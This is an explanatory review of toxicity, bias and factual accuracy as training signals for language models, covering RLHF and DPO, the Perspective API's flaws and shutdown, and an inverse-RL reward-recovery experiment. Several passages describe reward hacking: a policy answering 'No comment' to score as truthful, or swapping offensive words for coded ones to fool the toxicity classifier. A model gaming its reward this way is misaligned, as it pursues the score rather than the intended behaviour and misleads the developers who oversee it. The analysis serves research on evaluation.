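# Toxicity, bias and factual accuracy as training signals for aligning language models

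## What a training signal is and what the three signals measure

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. The model learns a wide command of language this way, along with the insults, stereotypes and mistakes in that text. Alignment here means further training that moves the model's behaviour towards what its developers and users want. The training algorithm for this needs a training signal, which is a score or preference that indicates which outputs are better than others.

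Research on alignment methods has often used low toxicity as the training signal, meaning roughly the absence of rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language. Demographic bias and factual accuracy are two other candidates, and some researchers hold that either could replace toxicity without any change to the method. The substitution is easy mathematically, but less obviously so given what each signal measures.

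A model that gets better at predicting text still needs a training signal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know about the misconception but should not state it as fact in half of its answers.

### From a pretrained model to an aligned one

The standard recipe has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT.

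The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case), and developers train the model to imitate them by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response a person wrote, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. The model is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, which here are outputs. Lowering the loss makes the demonstrated responses more probable.

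Demonstrations are costly to write, and they contain no examples of what to avoid. The second step therefore uses comparisons. Labelers see several responses to the same prompt and rank them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine at a time, which yields between six and 36 pairs per prompt. From these pairs developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number $r(x,y)$ for the response's quality. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

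$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance is 50%. If the first scores two points more, it is about 88%. Developers then choose the reward model's parameters to minimise

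$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair adds about 0.13 to this loss if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every response would change nothing. The reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score alone can't establish that a response is good.

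In the third step the policy writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring responses more probable, and it limits the size of each update to keep training stable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

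The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model produced by SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each response, so a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ loses about $2.3\beta$ points. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can lose variety and produce only a single high-scoring answer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

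Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same authors introduced, reaches the same objective by a shorter route. For any given reward, they start from the known form of the policy that maximises the objective above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the starting model's probability for each response, scale it up if the reward is high, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

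$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

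Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate text during training.

None of these formulas specifies what makes $y_w$ better than $y_l$. The loss is the same whether a contractor picked the winner for its helpfulness, a classifier picked it for its low toxicity, or a fact-checker picked it for its accuracy, so one signal can replace another without a change of method.

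### Where a signal can enter

Suppose a developer has a classifier that gives any text a toxicity score $t$ between 0 and 1. Before training a language model, the developer can use the classifier to delete every document with $t > 0.5$ from the pretraining text. Filters can also work without such a classifier. Ouyang and colleagues mention a project in which Ngo and others wrote a set of trigger phrases and removed documents that a language model was likely to follow with one of those phrases.

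The score can also decide which responses count as preferred. The developer generates two responses to a prompt, labels the one with the lower $t$ as $y_w$, and passes the pair to a reward model or to DPO. This discards the size of the gap between the scores, so the loss treats a pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 the same as a pair with 0.90 and 0.01. Alternatively, the developer can use the score as the reward itself, for instance $r = 1 - t$. PPO then optimizes it directly, so its exact size matters. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists human judges, trained models, fixed rules, knowledge bases and software tools as sources of such scores. When a program can check an answer outright, developers often skip the learned reward model. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes this variant as the RLHF objective with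 a verification function in place of the reward model.

Developers can also use a score to steer outputs without training the model. They can generate several responses and keep the one with the best score, or use the score to adjust the model's word choices as it writes. Detoxification refers to attempts to lower the toxicity of a model's outputs, whether through these decoding methods or through training.

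Many researchers start from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data instead of collecting their own preferences. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the AI company's dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one part, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they picked the more harmful one, and the response they didn't pick was treated as the preferred one. Anthropic didn't give them a definition of harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) stress in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that a preferred response in the harmless portion need only be less bad than the other response.

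Labels like these mix several signals. A worker may reject a response because it is rude, contains a stereotype or is inaccurate, but the label records only which response the worker rejected. Errors probably affect the labels least, since Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

### The signal in training and the measure in evaluation

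Researchers use a training signal to change a model and an evaluation measure to find out what changed, and the two can be quite different. For example, during InstructGPT's training, labelers put helpfulness first when the criteria conflicted. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the developers cared most about those.

Using the same instrument for both training and evaluation makes a good result hard to interpret. If a developer trains a model against a toxicity classifier and then evaluates it with that classifier, a better score might reflect politer text, or it might reflect text that exploits the classifier's blind spots. Bai and colleagues checked for this problem by splitting their comparisons into two halves, fitting a separate reward model to each, training the policy against one and scoring it with the other.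 If the first score keeps rising after the second has stopped, the policy is learning quirks of one reward model. The check can miss biases that the crowdworkers shared, because those will be in both halves.

### Toxicity, demographic association and factuality

The three signals correspond loosely to an older list of aims. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They described a harmless assistant as neither offensive nor discriminatory, which covers both toxicity and demographic bias, and their description of honesty started with giving accurate information. They also thought that honesty was the most objective of the three aims and might need less human input, whereas what people count as harmful varies with culture and context.

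Toxicity is rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language, such as "Only an idiot would ask that question." In practice, it means whatever a given classifier scores as toxic, and that classifier is most often the Perspective API, a free online service. According to *GLaM* (2021), the API's score is the probability that people would find a text rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to drive them out of a conversation. Such reactions depend on who is reading and in what setting. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking project that uses the same service, acknowledges that it lacks this context and offers no more precise definition of toxicity.

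A demographic association is a statistical link in a model's outputs between a social group and a trait, role or judgement. If a model writes a hundred stories about nurses and the nurse is a woman in 97 of them, the stories show an association, even though a single sentence such as "The nurse picked up her bag and went home" is unobjectionable. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes a common measure, which counts how often words for each group appear near a concept such as "mathematician" and compares the resulting shares with a reference distribution. With 80 male words, 20 female words and an even split as the reference, each share is off by 30 percentage points. The choice of reference matters because the same text can be judged biased when compared with an even split and unbiased when compared with the actual make-up of a profession, or the reverse.

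Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, instead measure bias by asking a model whether it agrees with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups. The bias score is the share of "yes" answers. Each response can be scored on its own, but the test measures what the model endorses when asked. A model could reject every statement and still portray nearly all nurses as women in the text it writes.

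Factuality is the agreement of a model's claims with the world or with a given source. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests agreement with the world, using questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. One of the false answers it lists is "Coughing can help stop a heart attack". Its standard is literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" also counts as false. Testing agreement with a source suits tasks such as summarising, where a claim fails if the source text does not contain it, even if it is true. Longer answers usually mix true and false claims, so checkers often break them into atomic claims, statements small enough to be true or false by themselves. "Marie Curie, who was born in Paris, won two Nobel Prizes" contains a false claim about her birthplace and a true one about her prizes. Factuality is also narrower than honesty, which concerns whether a speaker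 says what it believes. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty because they had no way to determine a model's beliefs.

A text can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. The sentence about coughing is polite but could get someone killed. "Canberra is the capital of Australia, you moron" is accurate and insulting. Each of the hundred nurse stories could pass a toxicity classifier without containing a false statement, since fiction makes few claims about the world. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* treats toxicity as a property of a single text and the biases it studies as properties of a distribution of texts. A reward of the form $r(x,y)$ scores one response at a time, so it suits toxicity well but fits a count-based measure of bias badly. Factuality is also a property of single responses, but the scorer needs something outside the response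 to check it against.

### Two ways for a signal to fail

Reward hacking means raising a score without making the improvement the score was meant to represent. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses the term for cases where optimising a stand-in reward produces behaviour that departs from the intended objective. TruthfulQA's definition of truth provides an example. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so, as Lin and colleagues note, a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. The benchmark addresses this by scoring informativeness separately. Using the truth score alone as a training signal would reward the policy for saying nothing.

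Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to measure things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies it to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police arrest some people who have committed no crime and miss others who have, so the score partly predicts where and whom the police arrest. Better data or a better algorithm would not fix this, because the problem is how the target is defined. Training signals for language models can have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, singles out "harmlessness" as a concept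 whose definition people dispute.

A measure can lack validity before anyone trains on it, whereas reward hacking arises only under optimisation and can affect a measure that looked sound beforehand. A toxicity classifier might agree with human judges on nearly every ordinary forum comment and still give good scores to some odd kind of text that nobody writes. That gap would hardly matter for evaluation, but it matters a great deal in training because each update moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including the odd text. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is partly meant to slow this down, and in choosing $\beta$ the developer is in effect guessing how far the signal can be trusted.

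## How a free classifier made toxicity the usual target

Researchers most often score toxicity with the Perspective API, a tool for moderating comment sections. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, released it in 2017 and plans to close it on 31 December 2026. The API returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. Because it was free and quick, it became the standard measure of toxicity, first in research on social media and then in research on language models. This helps explain why alignment research has targeted toxicity more often than demographic bias or factual accuracy.

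### From comment sections to language models

Jigsaw built Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team at a time when human moderators couldn't keep up. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe high-profile harassment campaigns and new legal pressure in that period, including a 2017 German law that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. According to the news site OODA Loop, the New York Times announced in June 2017 that Perspective would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year. By 2021 Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day.

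The method is ordinary supervised learning, in which people label comments as toxic or non-toxic and a neural network learns to predict the labels. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the version it used was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites, and had an AUC of 0.97. This means that a randomly chosen toxic comment has a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the next version, a single model for many languages that works on raw bytes instead of words, and reports tests on emoji-based hate, disguised spellings and comments that mix languages.

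Hartmann and colleagues give several reasons why researchers adopted Perspective. It was free and responded in about a tenth of a second, so a researcher sending one sentence at a time could score 100,000 of them in under three hours. It covered 18 languages, accepted unprocessed text and returned a single number. Jigsaw also published more documentation than companies usually do for such a tool, and the involvement of Google and Wikimedia made it credible before anyone had validated it.

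Gehman and colleagues scored at least 80 gigabytes of text, far more than they could have paid people to label. Reading toxic text for a living can also cause lasting psychological harm, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

Perspective also avoids the practical obstacles to scoring factuality or demographic bias, because it can score a sentence without outside information.

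Each new user then gave others a reason to adopt Perspective, because a shared measure makes results comparable. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) acknowledged that newer detectors might have been better, but used Perspective because researchers had already studied it closely and documented its limits. That reason is defensible, but it favours whichever tool became popular first.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline for judging other toxicity or hate speech detectors, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training text. The remaining 18 critique the tool. Hartmann sorted the papers by hand, and a language model given the same extracts agreed with him on the type of use in about 80% of cases, so the boundaries between the categories are somewhat blurry. The survey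 has no separate category for papers that used the score as a reward, so it shows how widely the tool spread but not how often researchers trained directly on its scores.

### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Perspective entered language-model research mainly through RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues built to test how easily a model slips into toxic text. They took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so they used Perspective to pick 25,000 from each quarter of its toxicity scale. They cut each of these 100,000 sentences in half to make a prompt and a continuation, and scored the halves separately. About 22,000 of the prompts scored at least 0.5, the cut-off for calling a text toxic.

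To test a model, a researcher feeds it each prompt, generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments), and sends them all to Perspective. Two numbers summarise the scores:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\,\max_{i \le K}\, t(c_{p,i}), \qquad \text{TP} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{i \le K}\, t(c_{p,i}) \ge 0.5\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, $c_{p,i}$ is the $i$-th of $K$ continuations of prompt $p$, and $t$ is the toxicity score. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

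GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 87% after toxic prompts. After non-toxic prompts, the figures were 0.52 and 50%. Even a model that Gehman and colleagues set to write in the style of Wikipedia produced something toxic for 44% of the non-toxic prompts.

These percentages can sound worse than they are because they rise with the number of attempts. If each of 25 continuations has the same independent chance $q$ of being toxic, the toxicity probability is $1-(1-q)^{25}$, which reaches 50% when $q$ is only about 2.7%. The same model would get 24% with ten continuations, the number *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses for its multilingual version of the test, and 13% with five. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the exact figures would differ, but results based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. Rare failures are still worth counting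 because, as *GLaM* notes, even one toxic suggestion in 100 could be a serious problem for an application.

Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective's scores against their own judgement. On 100 web documents, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. The samples were small and the judges were three of the paper's authors, but the drop matters for training because the classifier has to score the policy's own writing.

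HELM takes 1,000 of the same prompts, generates five continuations for each, and reports the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that Perspective marks as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found other differences from Gehman and colleagues' method. For example, HELM uses the score for the first passage that Perspective picks out instead of the score for the whole text. The two sets of results therefore can't be compared, although both come from Perspective. HELM also applies the API to the output of its other main text-generation tasks. Of the three continuations the HELM paper uses to illustrate its metric, only "son of an immigrant grocer" is marked toxic.

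### What the number means

Jigsaw's definition ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues object that toxic comments often have the opposite effect. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations attracted larger and deeper threads of replies. This evidence suggests that the effect varies from reader to reader. It doesn't completely refute the definition, since some people may leave a discussion while others stay to argue.

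The labels don't match the published definition either. The definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. An insult that everyone in a thread finds funny isn't toxic under the definition, but an annotator could label it toxic for rudeness alone. Perspective learned from these labels, so its scores reflect the looser rule.

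There is also some disagreement about whether the score is a probability. Gehman and colleagues say that it is, because Jigsaw calibrated the model, which means adjusting the scores so that about 70% of the comments that score 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say that the score corresponds to no real-world quantity, because Jigsaw did the adjustment on a set in which half of the comments were toxic. Both descriptions can be correct. If $\rho$ is the share of toxic comments in the text a researcher is actually studying, and toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, the real probability $p$ follows from Bayes' rule:

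$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With $t = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.05$, $p$ is about 0.11, so almost nine in ten documents that score 0.7 are not toxic. A developer who deletes every document above that score from such a collection may remove more non-toxic text than they expect. The correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, so it matters for a reward of $1-t$ but not for preference pairs.

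Perspective also scores each text without its context, so "I'm going to kill you" gets the same score whether a friend types it during a video game or a stranger sends it to a journalist. Hartmann and colleagues note that such classifiers tend to flag people who quote hateful remarks to rebut them and groups who have reclaimed a slur, and to over-flag African American English. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Meanwhile, hateful insinuation without an obvious slur often gets a low score. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) mentions research on German Telegram messages in which substituting well-known antisemitic codes lowered the scores substantially. A policy in training could learn to exploit this weakness by replacing offensive words while keeping the offensive meaning.

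Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its documentation. That is enough for a comment or a 20-token continuation, but *PolygloToxicityPrompts* allows continuations of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters in English. If the limit applied there, Perspective scored only about the first quarter of the longest outputs.

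### Retraining and the loss of comparability

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not request an older version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with the API in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen by nearly half, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 had moved the other way. The top quarter of the scale, which had contained 25,000 full sentences by design, now contained about 5,200.

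Many of the changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the prompts with the largest increases contained swearwords that the older model had missed, often because the writer had joined them to other words. The newer classifier was probably better, but scores from 2020 and 2023 were no longer directly comparable.

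In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of the 37 models then in the benchmark. The texts had not changed, but thirteen models got a different toxic fraction, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models largely kept their places.

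Since newer versions of the API tended to give lower scores, a new detoxification method could look better than it was when compared with scores copied from earlier papers. Pozzobon and colleagues found a likely case in UDDIA, a method published only a few months before their study with baseline results taken from an older paper. When they rescored all the texts together, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less well with the older methods than before. They recommend rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set of texts with each addition to detect changes in the API. Neither will be possible once Jigsaw turns the API off.

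### Differences between languages

Scores for the same content can also differ by language, even at the same time. Nogara and colleagues collected about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries and found a median toxicity score of 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 in the other countries. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder on Twitter, they machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085, whereas scores for Italian tweets and their English translations differed very little.

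Translation software might soften insults, which would make the English versions look too polite. Nogara and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Italian tweets translated into both German and English, and the results were similar. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German. The German scores also clustered at a few exact values, and the ten most common made up more than 10% of the total, which suggests a fault in the model. The researchers ruled out umlauts as the cause and found no words that could explain it, but they couldn't look inside the model.

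A moderator using a toxicity cut-off of 0.7 would have removed ten times more of the tweets in German than in English translation. A developer who used the same cut-off to filter pretraining text would presumably lose far more harmless text in German than in English. Nogara and colleagues gathered their scores in 2022 and 2023, so later retraining may have changed the gap.

The classifier can also underrate abusive text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. With a reward of $1-t$, where $t$ is the toxicity score, the Hindi insult would earn 0.90 and the English one 0.03. Training on that reward would teach a model to avoid the insult in English but would barely discourage it in Hindi.

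### One tool as filter, labeller and judge

These errors are harder to notice when researchers use Perspective at several stages of the same model's development, which Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation. For example, if Perspective scores the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, as early versions did, researchers who rely on it at several stages are less likely to notice the mistake.

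1. Before pretraining, the developer deletes documents with high toxicity scores. Pages that contain this sentence and others like it disappear, so the model sees less text in which gay people describe themselves.
2. The developer then needs examples of good and bad outputs and gets the labels from Perspective. The sentence goes into the toxic pile.
3. Training on those labels makes the sentence, and probably similar ones, less likely.
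4. Finally, the developer measures the trained model with Perspective or with a benchmark that relies on it. The model now rarely mentions being gay, and its toxicity score improves.

Each stage repeats the original mistake. The opposite mistake persists just as easily, since a hateful remark in coded language passes the filter, gets a non-toxic label and doesn't count against the model at the end.

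The final measurement can't expose either mistake, because it comes from the same classifier as the training signal.

RealToxicityPrompts itself has a small version of this circularity, because it used Perspective both to label training documents and to measure the result. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents with low toxicity scores, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Much of the improvement is probably real, given how often the researchers agreed with Perspective's scores. But they had checked that agreement on text GPT-2 produced before the extra training, so it isn't clear how well it held up afterward.

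*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports AUC values of 0.97 to 0.99 on test sets and treats them as sufficient grounds for using Perspective to sort training documents. Such high values show that the classifier reproduces the labels in those test sets, but not that the labels capture toxicity or that the classifier works on text from a model trained using it.

Human judges can provide a check that doesn't depend on the classifier. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) describes an attempt to change a model's behaviour with a small set of carefully written examples. The researchers aimed to lower the average of four Perspective scores, but they knew about the tool's biases and also hired people to rate the outputs. Three evaluators rated each sample from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it.

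It is uncertain how much damage circular evaluation has done. Hartmann and colleagues base their claims about it on qualitative evidence and their search of the literature, and they haven't measured the effect. They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Critics could examine Perspective because Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, some of its training data and its own bias tests, but nobody can examine closed tools in the same way. In one evaluation they cite, Perspective performed very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world conditions but still outperformed academic models.

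### Replacements and current practice

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. Anyone who wants to score new outputs after December will need a different classifier, but Jigsaw is not offering direct help with switching. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher limits after February 2026. The API was still working in late August 2026, when Hartmann and colleagues finished scoring 77 datasets containing about 5.9 million texts. They have released the scores as a fixed point of comparison for later tools.

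Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Researchers can download it and keep the same version throughout a project, so it won't be retrained without their knowledge. But its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers only seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. It would also be a poor second check on a model trained with Perspective, because the two classifiers probably share many errors.

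OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, like Perspective, and sorts text into 13 fixed categories of harm. Its users again depend on one company. They call the model by a name that always refers to the latest version, so OpenAI can change the model under that name, and a repeated measurement may not match the first.

Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models that judge text against a written policy. The user puts the policy in the prompt, which gives them more control over what the score means and makes it easier to account for context. For example, a policy can allow quoting a slur in order to criticise it. But two researchers with different policies can report results under the same tool's name while measuring different things. Hartmann and colleagues complain that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they did model versions. That problem seems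 easier to fix than Perspective's, since a researcher can publish the exact prompt and model version.

None of these tools prevents circular evaluation. A developer who filters, trains and evaluates with Llama Guard has the same problem as one who uses Perspective for all three. Hartmann and colleagues propose that no tool should be used both to label training data and to evaluate the resulting model. In the meantime, they recommend human labels where possible, or human labels combined with well-calibrated open models.

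The newer tools cover more of what a model should avoid. Instructions for making a nerve agent can be polite enough to pass a toxicity classifier, but a written policy can prohibit them by name. OpenAI, Meta and Google all offer tools of this kind, so policy-based categories appear to be replacing the single toxicity score as the way developers describe harmful text. This doesn't show what those companies use as rewards in their own training, and neither does the survey of 241 papers, because a developer can filter data or choose a reward without publishing anything about it. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports from 2021 and 2024 that Google and DeepMind filtered pretraining text with Perspective. Researchers kept using the tool for longer, and the archive of scored datasets includes one from a language-model evaluation published in 2026.

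## An experiment that treats the signals as interchangeable

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy. In 2024 a group based at Imperial College London applied IRL to language models to see whether they could recover the reward behind a model's training from its outputs. All of their experiments used toxicity, but they wrote that signals for demographic bias or factual accuracy could take its place "without loss of generality".

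In mathematics, that phrase means that one case can stand for all the others because the same argument covers them. The group was therefore claiming that the argument for their method applied equally to other signals, not just that the method might be worth trying on them. Whether they were right depends largely on what information each signal needs.

### How to recover a reward

The experiment has four steps.

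1. The researchers take a model that has been through SFT and train it further with RLHF, using a toxicity reward they know. Knowing the reward lets them check their answer later.
2. They gather examples of the model's behaviour before and after RLHF.
3. They fit a new reward that gives the "after" examples higher scores than the "before" examples.
4. They train the original SFT model again, this time on the recovered reward, and compare its toxicity with that of the model trained on the known reward.

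The group also ran a toy version in which a model completed prompts with adjectives. The known reward was about 0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list and about −0.5 for one on a toxic list, plus random noise. Before RLHF, 151 of the model's 500 adjectives came from the toxic list. After training, 499 of the 500 came from the non-toxic list, but the model used only 31 different adjectives from that list instead of 50.

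In the main experiment, a frozen language model turns each output $o$ into a list of numbers $\phi(o)$, called features. The researchers train only a linear layer, or reward head, on top of it:

$$R(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o).$$

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and $\theta$ holds the weights. The prompt doesn't appear in the formula.

To choose the weights, the researchers use a margin loss. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of a non-toxic example minus the reward of a toxic one. The loss pushes $\Delta$ above a minimum margin $m$, and it multiplies the penalty by a factor $c$ if the toxic example scores higher. A loss that fits this description is

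$$\ell(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \Delta \ge m,\\ m - \Delta & \text{if } 0 \le \Delta < m,\\ m + c\,|\Delta| & \text{if } \Delta < 0. \end{cases}$$

For the smaller of their two models, the researchers set both $m$ and $c$ to 5. A non-toxic example that scores seven points above a toxic one then adds nothing to the loss. If it scores two points above, it adds 3, and if it scores two points below, it adds 15. Mistakes therefore influence the weights much more than narrow successes.

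### What the experiment found

The group used two models from Pythia, a family of open models designed for interpretability research. They have 70 million and 410 million parameters, so both are tiny compared with commercial models. Both had already undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

The researchers took the examples for fitting the reward from a Jigsaw dataset of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic comments, using 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. In the main condition, these comments appear to have replaced the model's own outputs, with toxic comments as the "before" examples and non-toxic ones as the "after". The group describes this as learning from perfect demonstrations. This setup makes the third step very similar to training an ordinary toxicity classifier, and probably easier than recovering a reward from the uneven outputs of a real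 model.

The group reports that the recovered reward classified 84% of comments correctly for the 70M model and 89% for the 410M model. Their breakdown of the errors works out to lower overall accuracies of 75% and 85%. The 70M reward recognised 99% of the non-toxic test comments but only half of the toxic ones, while the 410M reward recognised 74% of the non-toxic comments and 95% of the toxic ones. The reported accuracies and the error breakdown may come from different points in training.

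These percentages measure agreement with Jigsaw's labels, but the method is meant to find the reward that trained the model. The 410M reward did worse at that, agreeing with the known reward on only 72% of the test comments. The two were about equally accurate against the labels but made different mistakes. The 410M reward could be good enough as a toxicity classifier, but an auditor who wants to know what a developer rewarded would get the wrong answer on more than a quarter of the comments.

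The group then measured toxicity at each stage as the share of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that led to toxic text. The last column of the table below comes from a second condition, in which the researchers recovered a reward from an RLHF run that had gone badly.

| Model | After SFT | After RLHF | Retrained on recovered reward | Retrained on reward from failed RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% | 16.51% |
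| Pythia 410M | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% | 23.60% |

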